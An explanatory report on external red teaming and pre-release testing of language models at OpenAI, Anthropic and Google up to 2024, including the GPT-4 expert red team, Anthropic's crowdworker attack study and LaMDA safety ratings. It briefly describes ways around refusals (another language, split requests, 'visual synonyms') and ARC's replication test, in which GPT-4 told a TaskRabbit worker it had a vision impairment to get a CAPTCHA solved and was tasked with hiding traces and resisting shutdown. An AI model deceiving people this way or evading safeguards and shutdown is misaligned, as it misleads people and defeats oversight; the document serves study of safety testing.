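# External testing of AI models at Google and Meta before 2024, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

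## What counts as testing by outsiders before release

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models. External testing is testing of a model by people or organisations outside its developer. Between 2019 and 2023, four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let outsiders test language models before release, though they began at different times and gave the outsiders very different terms. In July 2023, all four and three other companies made voluntary promises at the White House that included external testing.

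The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, gives three reasons for using external testers. They can confirm a developer's safety claims, apply independent methods and add expertise. The term "external testing" covers both a virologist who spends a month with an unfinished model and a temporary worker paid by the hour to type insults at a chatbot. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six published exercises and finds that they differed in purpose, the model tested, the people involved and what happened to the findings. A comparison of developers has to specify these details first.

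### From base model to released product

A language model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Given the question "How do I pick a lock?", it may explain how or add four more questions about locks, since a web page could continue either way.

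In the second stage, developers train the model further on sample answers, and on ratings from people who compare its answers, so that it follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or soften its answers to them. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, and they save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. They then add other software around the finished model, such as filters that block harmful inputs and outputs.

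A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions of a model, and a tester may see only one or two of them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the tradeoffs between testing early and late versions. A checkpoint without safeguards lets testers examine the model's raw abilities early enough to influence later training. It is also harder to use, often less capable than the final model, and a poor guide to how safe the product will be. A late version with its filters in place is closer to what the public will get, but its refusals may hide what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. One test of a model can therefore give alarming results and another reassuring ones, even if both are honest.

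### Three forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Three forms of release are enough for the models compared here.

A developer can put a model inside a product, such as a chat website. The model stays on the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse, quickly tighten filters or withdraw it. The developer can also offer the model through a paid application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. Researchers learn more through an API than through a chat window because they can send prompts automatically and in bulk, and some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through it. The company still sees the traffic and can cut a user off.

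An open-weight release takes that control away. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it. Nobody can call the copies back. Users can undo the safety fine-tuning with further training, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. The gains are real too: outside researchers can study the model directly, and people who could never afford to train one can adapt it to, say, a minority language. (Downloading a model is still not the same as being able to use it. As Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out, someone has to supply the computing infrastructure to run it.)

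A developer can also release a model in steps. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI also planned a staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It offered the model as a hosted service first and intended to publish the weights later, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

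Testing before release matters more for open weights than for hosted models. A company can try to fix a hosted model when someone finds a fault that testers missed, but faulty copies of open weights stay in circulation. The tests should also differ, because testers of a chat product can reasonably leave the filters on, while testers of open weights have to consider what the model will do after a stranger retrains it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore calls for additional tests, on top of the usual ones, before anyone publishes weights.

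### Red teaming and evaluation

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security specialists adopted it for colleagues who imitate intruders. In AI, red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, to find its faults. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, breaks the usual exercise into four steps: the organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse what they find to fix it and test later models. The third step consists mostly of typing prompts, reading the answers and adapting the prompts.

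If a model refuses to explain how to hot-wire a car, a red teamer might try known ways around the refusal. They might ask again in Swahili, in which the model has probably had less training, or split the request into innocent-looking questions about ignition switches and wires.

An evaluation, by contrast, is a test with a fixed set of tasks or questions and a way of scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and treats adversarial probing as a separate kind of test. In the car thief example, an evaluator might write 200 requests for help with stealing vehicles, give them all to the model and count the refusals. The next year, the evaluator can give the same 200 requests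 to a new model and compare the two counts.

Red teamers can follow hunches and tailor their attacks to the system they are testing, but a different team might well find different faults, and a team that finds none has not shown that the system has none. An evaluation gives a number that others can reproduce, but it covers only the risks that somebody thought to write questions about, and those questions may have been in the model's training data. Developers therefore use findings from one method to inform the other. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that after red teamers noticed GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, OpenAI built further evaluations of that ability.

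Red teaming and evaluation are harder to tell apart when people save hostile prompts and reuse them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of these prompts, and who call that work red teaming. In this report, writing the prompts by probing a model counts as red teaming, and running the finished collection to count failures is an evaluation.

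### Five questions about any test

Five questions cover most of the differences between exercises. They overlap with a longer set that Feffer and colleagues wrote for red teams.

1. Who tests, and who chooses and pays the testers?
2. Which version of the model do they get, and with what access?
3. When do they test, relative to release?
4. Who designs the tests and writes the report?
5. Does anyone publish the results, and can the results change or delay the release?

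The choice of testers affects the findings. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers with limited time repeatedly returned to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Subject experts had fewer limits on their time and explored risks in more detail. Money and future access also matter, since a tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue testing over time. Much external testing would not meet that definition, so "external" and "independent" should not be used interchangeably.

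Black-box access, the usual starting point, means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and white-box access, which gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune. Black-box testing can still be informative, particularly if the developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests, but it leaves more doubt about a negative result because the model may have an ability that never appeared in its answers.

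Outside testers often have little time with a model before release. Charnock and colleagues describe access ranging from none to more than 20 working days, and note that the research group Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access more than a few weeks before launch has been rare. A few days may be enough to run a ready-made evaluation, but they leave little time to build and debug a new one for an unfamiliar model and then run it again.

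Outsiders can do a lot of work on a test without controlling its design. Adan and colleagues distinguish having authority over the framework (what counts as harm, how to score it) from contributing content to someone else's. Their example is a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running the models. Something similar can happen between a company and its testers. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams generally first decide which areas to test, and outside experts then narrow or widen them.

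Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led to public examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found. Withholding some examples is defensible, since a working method for misuse is itself dangerous. Publication also doesn't show whether the findings influenced the developer, who may fix a fault without disclosing it, or describe one frankly and launch anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. In a paper written for OpenAI, Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some accountability for the risks it uncovers.

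### Three borderline cases

The first case is a contracting firm whose workers write hostile prompts for an unreleased model. Their work is external because they are not the developer's employees, and it takes place before release. It counts as testing if somebody examines the answers for faults. If the prompts go straight into the training data and nobody checks the answers, the workers are producing training material. Even when the work meets all three conditions, the developer has probably chosen and paid the firm, written the instructions and kept the results, which makes this about the least independent form of external testing.

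Members of the public with early access to a chatbot are harder to classify. They are external, unlike employees who try out their own company's product (dogfooding), but whether their trial comes before release depends on where release begins. On Solaiman's scale, access for a selected group is already a kind of release. A workable rule is that a trial by people the company has picked comes before release, while opening a waiting list that anyone may join counts as release, however slowly the company admits people. The trial counts as testing if the company asks people to look for faults and gives them a way to report what they find, but not if they simply use the chatbot.

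An academic who tests a model after launch is an external tester, but not a pre-release one. She may well be the most independent of the three, since the company did not select her and does not edit her paper. However, her access to hosted models is limited. Charnock and colleagues explain that the product's safeguards can obscure the upper limit of the model's abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave her with too few answers for a statistically sound result. If the weights are open, she can inspect and retrain the model freely, perhaps more freely than anyone who saw it before release, but copies have already been distributed. Her findings can help with the next model, but she counts as a pre-release tester of that model only if she gets access before it ships.

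### The releases, 2019 to 2024

Each date is when people not chosen by the company first got access to the model, or when the model was announced if it was not released at first. "API" means the paid interface described above, including any free trial period.

| Date | Model or product | Developer | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Open weights, in four stages |
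| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | API, at first by application |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | Announcement only; limited demonstration app from August 2022 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | Announcement only; API for selected developers from March 2023 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (images) | OpenAI | Product, at first by waiting list; API from November 2022 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Weights for approved researchers |
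| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Public demonstration; weights, with the largest version on request |
| November 2022 | Galactica | Meta | Open weights; public demonstration, withdrawn within days |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Product |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Weights for approved researchers |
| March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | Chat product and API, by application |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Product; API by waiting list |
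| March 2023 | Bard | Google | Product, by waiting list |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Open weights |
| December 2023 | Gemini Pro | Google | Product (inside Bard) and API |
| February 2024 | Gemini Ultra | Google | Product, by subscription |

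## How OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers

During GPT-2's staged release in 2019, OpenAI let outside researchers study the model while it withheld the larger versions from the public. It feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI says it eventually published the two largest versions partly because it had so far found little evidence of misuse. It also cites beneficial uses, its research partnerships and discussions with people in other fields about what to publish.

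These partnerships were more like joint research than pre-launch checks. GPT-2 was a base model with no refusals to get around, and the partners studied the harms its text might cause. OpenAI also decided who took part. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large models, proposed giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board", partly so that testers would not have to worry about whether they would be invited back. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to choose their own testers.

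### DALL-E 2 and the first invited experts

Ahmad and colleagues mention only preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They date OpenAI's external red teaming from the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI picked testers for their expertise in particular areas. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an Anthropic study by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), reports that the DALL-E 2 testing covered harms including bias, harassment, disinformation and the misuse of trademarks.

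The DALL-E testers also found a way around the safeguards against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", innocent phrases for things that look like the blocked content. For example, "spilled red paint" is a visual synonym for a pool of blood. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response before it released the system to the public.

Ahmad and colleagues list the launches for which OpenAI has published accounts of red teaming, and ChatGPT is not among them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it already had outside experts testing GPT-4. ChatGPT's absence from the list doesn't prove that no outsider tested it, but it does mean that OpenAI's practice was less regular than it would seem from DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 alone.

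### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. It released the model in March 2023, which left about seven months for testing and repairs. More than 50 experts took part. OpenAI looked mainly for people in 13 fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

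*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a *Financial Times* article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the experts. The interviewees included a computational chemist, a lawyer from Nairobi and a community college English teacher who tested for effects on students' learning. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of the interviewees were paid about $100 an hour. If those figures hold for 50 people, OpenAI would have paid $50,000 to $200,000 for 500 to 2,000 hours of testing, an average of roughly 40 to 150 hours for each of the 13 fields.

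OpenAI first directed testers to the areas it expected to be riskiest, based partly on known problems with earlier models and partly on what users were becoming interested in. It adjusted the plan as results came in, and ran several rounds so that testers could try the model again after new safeguards were added.

The experts saw several versions of GPT-4. The least restricted, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had few safeguards. Others were earlier versions of the released model, with safeguards still under development. OpenAI left the base model out of its comparison because the experts had found it hard to draw out the behaviour they were interested in. OpenAI's own staff ran an adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before the release, according to the system card.

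Many of the findings depended on the testers' knowledge. Testers working on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that the model sometimes cut several hours off the research without losing accuracy. They could also tell that many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have set a weapons-maker back. Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. Another tester connected the model to tools for searching papers, looking up molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a harmless chemical, a leukaemia drug. The tester then ordered one of the proposed compounds, and it arrived at a home address even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

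OpenAI wrote the public account of this testing, and at least one tester has given a more alarming one. According to the system card, testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent and, with added tools, to find somewhere to have it made. Both accounts may be true, since a molecule the model suggests may not work. But people who read only the system card would probably have been less worried than White was.

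OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model and tighten its policies. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months. But Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who tested the model in English and Farsi, still found stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions, and more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. OpenAI launched the model with such problems and said many risks remained. OpenAI thanks the testers by name in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans.

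OpenAI also admits that its choice of testers introduced biases. It selected people for their research or experience in the risk areas, so most were highly educated or had worked in industry, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thinks that its way of finding people favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Boru Gollo, the lawyer from Nairobi, was the only African tester. The pool was much broader for GPT-4o in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries.

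### The test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, focused on a narrower question in the GPT-4 exercise. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became a separate organisation called METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning it could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

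A language model by itself only produces text, so somebody has to connect it to something that acts on the text. ARC Evals gives an example of its procedure on an early version of its website:

1. The testers put the model in a loop that repeatedly asks for its next action. They describe the tools it can use, such as a browser and a remote server that runs code, and give it a task.
2. The model produces an action. If the action is safe and legal, the testers have it carried out and return the result. If it could do harm, they simulate the result. An email to a stranger, for example, goes to an ARC researcher, who answers it according to the experiment's instructions.
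3. The testers watch where the model gets stuck and make small changes to the prompt, to see whether it can then finish the task.

For GPT-4, the program around the model also let it reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether such a program, given a small amount of money and an account with a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

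The TaskRabbit task produced the best-known episode of the testing. GPT-4 messaged a worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Getting past a CAPTCHA was one of many steps that replication would require, and ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replication as a whole.

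OpenAI discloses two large limitations of that negative result. First, ARC could not fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting alone does not. Second, ARC tested earlier versions of the model, which were held back partly by their weakness at handling long texts and solving some problems. The released version was better at both. OpenAI writes that ARC would need to test the released version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge that version reliably.

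OpenAI is less careful in the introduction to the same system card, where it gives the conclusion that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own. If "current" means the model OpenAI was launching, this conclusion is about a model ARC had not tested.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it did not audit GPT-4 or Claude, and calls the two exercises informal pilots or research collaborations. They took place under non-disclosure agreements, and the testers had no right or duty to share their findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform a release decision, and METR adds that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. ARC was external to OpenAI, but its test would not have been independent in the sense that Adan and colleagues use, which requires that evaluators can communicate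 their findings freely.

### OpenAI's later tests in 2023

OpenAI again used outside experts to test GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports their findings in six areas, including medical advice, disinformation and hateful content. Testers with medical training found that the model could misread which side of the patient a scan showed.

Two larger groups also had early access. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the model through Be My Eyes, an app that describes their surroundings, and reported faults such as the model describing a menu item that did not exist. More than a thousand software developers also used the model, and OpenAI analysed samples of their traffic. The Be My Eyes users count as external testers because they belonged to a selected group and reported what went wrong. It is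 less clear that the developers count, since OpenAI seems to have learned about risks mainly by watching how they used the model.

OpenAI didn't repeat the replication test for GPT-4V. It reused the GPT-4 assessment on the grounds that image input did not meaningfully change the model's abilities in that area. This is debatable, because ARC's version of GPT-4 had needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, while OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4V included solving CAPTCHAs. OpenAI noted in the same document that this skill lets AI systems use services meant for humans. It had also described the GPT-4 result as preliminary.

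In September 2023, the month it published the GPT-4V card, OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network. It planned to consult this standing pool of paid experts at different stages of a model's development, instead of recruiting a new group before each big launch. OpenAI still chose the members and decided which of them to ask about each model.

### Anthropic's study with crowdworkers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first large exercise with outside testers was quite unlike the one for GPT-4. For the study by Ganguli and colleagues, Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, and recorded 38,961 attacks on its models. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

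Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack had been from 0 to 4. Anthropic supplied example topics but let workers choose their own and decide what counted as harmful.

The workers didn't know which of 12 models they were talking to. Anthropic had built four kinds of assistant in three sizes, in order to compare ways of making a model safer:

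- a plain language model with an example conversation in its prompt
- a model whose prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model that generated 16 answers, from which a second model picked the least harmful
- a model trained further on people's preferences between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback

The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while size made little difference for the other three kinds. The models that filtered 16 answers were the hardest to attack at any size, but often because they were evasive.

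This study was research that Anthropic designed, not an independent check before a release. Anthropic's staff built the models, wrote the instructions, selected and paid the workers, and analysed the results. They wanted to know which safety methods work and whether those methods still work in larger models, not whether a particular product was ready for the public. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, months after the study came out.

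Anthropic also used the workers' choices between answers to train the model that scored harmfulness. To get enough data, it directed 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks at a single assistant, the largest of those with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt. Part of the exercise was therefore closer to data collection than to testing, although Anthropic did analyse the answers for faults.

About 50 of the 324 crowd workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Anthropic did not know what expertise any of the workers had. Recognising an insult or a racist joke takes no special training, but a worker without training in chemistry can't tell a working recipe for a poison from a plausible wrong one.

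Anthropic released the study's full set of attacks for other researchers to use, along with the workers' instructions and pay, the statistical methods, and a demographic survey that 115 of the workers had completed. Because the study had tested earlier models, outsiders could not learn from this material how the version of Claude released in March 2023 would behave.

### ARC's test of Claude and the biosecurity experts

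A few outsiders had access to Claude before it went on sale. Anthropic says in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it had given selected safety researchers access since 2022. ARC had access for an evaluation similar to the one it did for OpenAI. In the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) dates the tests of both companies' models to the first half of 2023 and identifies the Anthropic model as Claude 2, which came out that July. METR refers only to "Claude", so it is uncertain which version or versions ARC had before release.

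Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) is a set of answers that the company also sent as a letter on 5 October. One answer, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, confirms that ARC evaluated Anthropic's systems for dangerous capabilities, such as gathering resources, copying themselves and becoming hard to shut down. It gives no model version, date, procedure or result for ARC's work. The same answer mentions tests by HELM, a Stanford University project that compares language models. In another answer, Anthropic promised to publish a model card (a document on a model's purpose, limitations and performance) with every future release.

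The testers published the first detailed public account of such tests on Claude. *ARC Evals new report* announced it in August 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were both already public. The tests covered agents (models connected to tools, as described above) built on both companies' models. The full report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023), found that the agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to replication. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could make the agents substantially more competent, even if it did not target replication. They also warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless someone ran further evaluations while those models were still in training.

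Stein-Perlman believed in May 2024 that METR had received no special access from either company since those first tests. That later changed. METR lists among its recent work a review of Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, published in March 2026, and a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring systems.

Anthropic's other exercise of early 2023 was about biological weapons. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published that July, reports more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts used a secure interface to a model without the monitoring and enforcement tools active on Anthropic's public products. They found that models could sometimes give detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level, and Anthropic thought the danger could become real within two or three years. In response, it changed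 its training and added filters to its public model. Anthropic did not publish the experts' names or number, the model version, the questions or the scores, explaining that the details were highly sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold the questions, though less obviously a reason to withhold the model version. Claude and Claude 2 both launched during the six months, so some of the testing probably took place after the public had access to a model.

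### Where the two companies differed

From DALL-E 2 onwards, OpenAI gathered outside experts when it had a product to release, gave them successive versions and wrote up the results in a document published with the product. Anthropic's best-documented work was instead organised around research questions. The crowdworker study compared safety methods, and Anthropic described the biosecurity project as a trial run for a procedure that it could repeat in other fields. Of the Anthropic exercises, only ARC's was clearly a test of a particular product before its release, and Anthropic published the least about it.

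OpenAI and Anthropic also paid for different kinds of labour, though they may have spent similar amounts. At Mechanical Turk rates, Anthropic's 38,961 conversations would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000, within the range estimated above for GPT-4. Anthropic got a very large sample of attacks by people with no known expertise, enough to compare 12 models statistically. OpenAI got a small number of specialists who could judge whether an answer about a nerve agent or a software flaw was correct, but their findings were harder to count or repeat. Anthropic's comparable expert work was its biosecurity project, which went deeper into one subject. The project's 150 hours on biology equal the upper estimate for each of OpenAI's 13 fields, assuming OpenAI's hours were spread evenly.

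Anthropic released tens of thousands of raw attacks, while OpenAI showed a few examples that it called "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks. OpenAI disclosed more about tests tied to a product. It named its experts, described their findings by field, and explained the flaws in ARC's test in enough detail for others to criticise OpenAI's conclusion. Anthropic confirmed that ARC had tested its systems and gave only general findings from the biosecurity work. In a comment to the US government that June, Anthropic (2023) had asked for external red teaming to be mandatory.

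## How Google reviewed LaMDA, PaLM and Bard internally

Until late 2023, Google relied mainly on its own staff to judge whether a language model was ready for the public. It announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out. PaLM, a much larger general-purpose model, followed in April 2022. For most of this period, outsiders could read about the two models but not use them freely. In March 2023, Google released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. Google used the same internal ethics procedure, the AI Principles review, both in the years when it restricted access and for the Bard launch.

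### The AI Principles review

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They set seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and originally ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons. Six months later, Google described three groups that would apply the principles. A responsible innovation team of ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and other specialists did the daily work and made the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge. A council of senior executives ranked above both groups.

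An outline of the process by Google has four steps, and Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* fills in some of the detail:

1. Intake. A team that is building a model, dataset or product feature asks for a review. Reviewers also look through upcoming research papers and product ideas. They then pick out the principles that apply.
2. Analysis. The reviewers weigh the possible benefits and harms, consider earlier decisions much as a court considers precedents, and consult colleagues who specialise in privacy, security or fairness.
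3. Decision. They approve the project, approve it with conditions or turn it down. If it might affect several products, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business leaders, makes the final decision.
4. Adjustment. The team makes the changes that the reviewers asked for. Common conditions were more fairness testing and a published description of the model or dataset.

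Reviewers measured a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its likelihood and frequency, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as patients going without a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease. Reviewers approved most projects on the condition that the team adopted their suggestions. A Google team called ProFair (short for "product fairness") tested products for weaknesses and biases. Another 423 employees in 98 offices helped as trained volunteers.

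Most teams could decide for themselves whether to submit their work for review. Google wrote in 2022 that a team "can request" a review before launch, and that teams from Search, YouTube and other flagship products had done so. The fullest outside account is a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and work in delicate areas such as biometrics or children, which required a "sensitive topics" review.

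Google had stricter rules for what its researchers published about AI than for many of the AI products it sold. The compulsory review of papers had caused a bitter dispute. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, lost their jobs in December 2020 and February 2021 after a conflict over fairness in the company's AI research. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* mentions only that "a prominent researcher" left and that Google then made its research review more consistent and transparent.

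By the end of 2023, Google's written rule for products was stricter. *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states that Google reviews "all generative AI projects", meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It gives no starting date, so it is unclear whether the rule applied when Bard launched in March. It also reports more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than double the number in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier reference to "thousands" of reviews since 2019, unless the company had changed what it counted. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much scrutiny any one model received.

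The reviewers could advise, set conditions and refuse, but the executives on the council made the final decision on anything that affected several products, which would nearly always include a new language model. Some of these executives ran the parts of the company that wanted new products.

Google sometimes consulted outsiders. When one team was building a dataset that maps land use from satellite images, reviewers worked with the World Resources Institute and BSR, an organisation that specialises in business and human rights. These experts advised on safeguards for the dataset, which is quite different from having outsiders look for failures in an unreleased chatbot.

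Google developed LaMDA, PaLM and the first version of Bard outside DeepMind, which was then a separate AI laboratory within Alphabet. DeepMind had its own review process until April 2023, when Google merged it with the research team Google Brain.

### How raters scored LaMDA for safety

The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) explains how Google scored the safety of the model's answers.

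Google's researchers first wrote three groups of rules that LaMDA's answers should never break. One covered harm, including dangerous instructions and medical or financial advice. Another covered unjust treatment of people, such as slurs and stereotypes, and the last covered harmful misinformation and divisive opinions.

People then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, each five to ten exchanges long. In some they talked about anything they liked, in some they raised a sensitive subject, and in others they tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules. LaMDA had no safety filters at this stage.

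Next, three crowdworkers judged each answer. A contractor supplied the pool of 116 workers, all in the United States. An answer counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of the three saw no violation. About 14% of the 48,348 answers failed.

Google used the ratings to train LaMDA to predict whether an answer would pass. The model then drafted several answers to each message, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. For the final test, the researchers gave LaMDA 1,458 turns from hostile conversations kept out of the training data, and crowdworkers rated the replies.

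| Version of LaMDA | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 84.8% |
| 137 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 88.0% |
| 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 93.8% |
| 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 95.2% |

Fine-tuning cut the largest model's failures from roughly 175 answers to 70. It also improved safety far more than size did, since the smallest model with fine-tuning did better than the largest without it. But the crowdworkers still did better than LaMDA when Google had them write the replies themselves.

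The score measures how well LaMDA had learned Google's rules, as American crowdworkers applied them to conversations in English. It is a poor measure of how bad the remaining failures were, because a mild stereotype and instructions for self-harm each counted as one unsafe answer. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that most participants found common problems but not rare ones. Rare problems could matter a great deal in a product with millions of users.

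The crowdworkers were outsiders who worked before any release, so this was external testing in the weak sense that applies to contractors. However, they mostly did the rating, and the people who attacked the model were mostly Google employees. A survey of those who wrote the conversations covered 106 volunteers, some counted more than once, and 20 crowdworkers. The paper describes the whole group as a mix of employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers. In Anthropic's crowdworker study later that year, outsiders carried out all the attacks. Anthropic published those attacks, while Google assured its participants that it would not release the data.

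Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that a more thorough effort would run continuously with more diverse participants, and that working with "trusted partners" could help build public confidence in such models.

### Who else tried LaMDA

In May 2022, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying an improved version of LaMDA. Thousands of employees had already tested it. Quartz reported that Google would next invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. Google began opening the app to small groups of users in the United States on 25 August (SiliconANGLE, 2022), and by October it was taking registrations in New Zealand.

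The users could try three narrow demonstrations. In the first, they named a place and explored it in their imagination. In the second, they gave LaMDA a goal and it returned a list of subtasks. In the third, they talked with LaMDA about dogs and could try to steer it onto other subjects. They could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google (2022) planned to use the ratings to improve its products. Google described external feedback as "the next, most helpful step to improve LaMDA".

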